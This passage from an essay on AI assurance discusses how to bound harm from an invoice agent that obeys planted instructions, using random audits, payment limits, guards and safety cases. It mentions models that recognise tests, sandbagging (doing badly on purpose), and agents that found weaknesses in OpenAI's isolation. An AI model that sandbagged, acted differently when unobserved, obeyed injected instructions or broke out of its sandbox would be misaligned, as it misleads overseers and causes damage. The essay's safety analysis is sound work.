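Byrnes argues that nobody understands advanced AI well enough to make a similar prediction. He is mainly concerned about a future system that could run companies by itself in a world unlike its test environment. One reader replied that engineers could still make AI highly reliable at much narrower tasks. Byrnes compared this to a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track, which is little evidence of how reliable it would be when driven fast in cold rain. Both points are fair, and the invoice agent is closer to the narrow case because its tests can use the same inbox and tools as its daily work.

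The invoice company can also avoid the recognition problem by auditing real work. If it chooses messages at random after the agent has dealt with them, nothing in a message can reveal that someone will check it. About 230 real planted instructions would give an 80% chance of detecting that the agent obeys 9% of them instead of 5%. If 1 in 1,000 messages contains a planted instruction and the company receives 20,000 messages a day, that many would arrive in under two weeks, although someone would still have to find them. This works because the company can afford a few wrong payments. It does not work for an event such as the attack on Hugging Face, where the first failure in real use already causes the damage.

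### Limits that don't depend on the model's behaviour

A company can also bound the damage without predicting the response. Suppose the bank refuses to send more than $20,000 a day to new payees. Losses through new payees then can't exceed $7.3 million a year, however often the agent obeys planted instructions and whether or not it recognises tests. This bound is loose, but it assumes only that the agent can't change the limit and that no payment to a new payee can bypass it.

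*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends this kind of design. Engineers define a region of operation in which the system is safe, such as a range of pressures and temperatures in a nuclear plant, and a separate guard keeps the system inside it. They also define a "design basis", the worst conditions that the system must withstand. A simple guard is much easier to verify than a learned model, because verifying the model would require understanding how it works in every circumstance, which is seldom possible.

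In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby found that the AI safety frameworks they examined relied on weaker methods. Developers had testers attack the model to find problems, then dealt with those problems by adjusting the model itself. In the stage model, this improves the response without adding a safeguard, so nothing else prevents damage if the model still responds unsafely after the training.

A guard can work as designed and still fail to prevent an accident. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has been caused by a failure to verify that the aircraft's systems met their safety requirements. The faults were in the requirements or in earlier steps, such as the hazard analysis. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. OpenAI's isolation failed more directly. The company had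 tested it, but agents found weaknesses that nobody knew about. An analyst who treats a limit as certain has to consider whether a capable agent could remove it.

A safety case makes such assumptions easier to challenge. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The 5% figure in the chain depends on the unstated assumption that the invoice company's agent behaves in tests as it does in use. The company's safety case could state that claim and give the evidence for it.

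### Evidence that a system can't do the damage

If a model can't carry out an attack even when it tries, whether it would behave differently unobserved doesn't matter. This argument avoids most of the difficulty with adaptive responses, but it works only if the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. A model that recognises a test could do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers also tend to remove restrictions to get the best performance, as OpenAI and AISI both did, and this makes the test more dangerous.

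The system in use must also be no more capable than the system tested. METR concluded that the Hugging Face agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time. A test that shows one agent is harmless therefore doesn't show that a thousand agents that can share their work are harmless. Evidence that a model is incapable also doesn't apply to a stronger model. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it acknowledges that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved.
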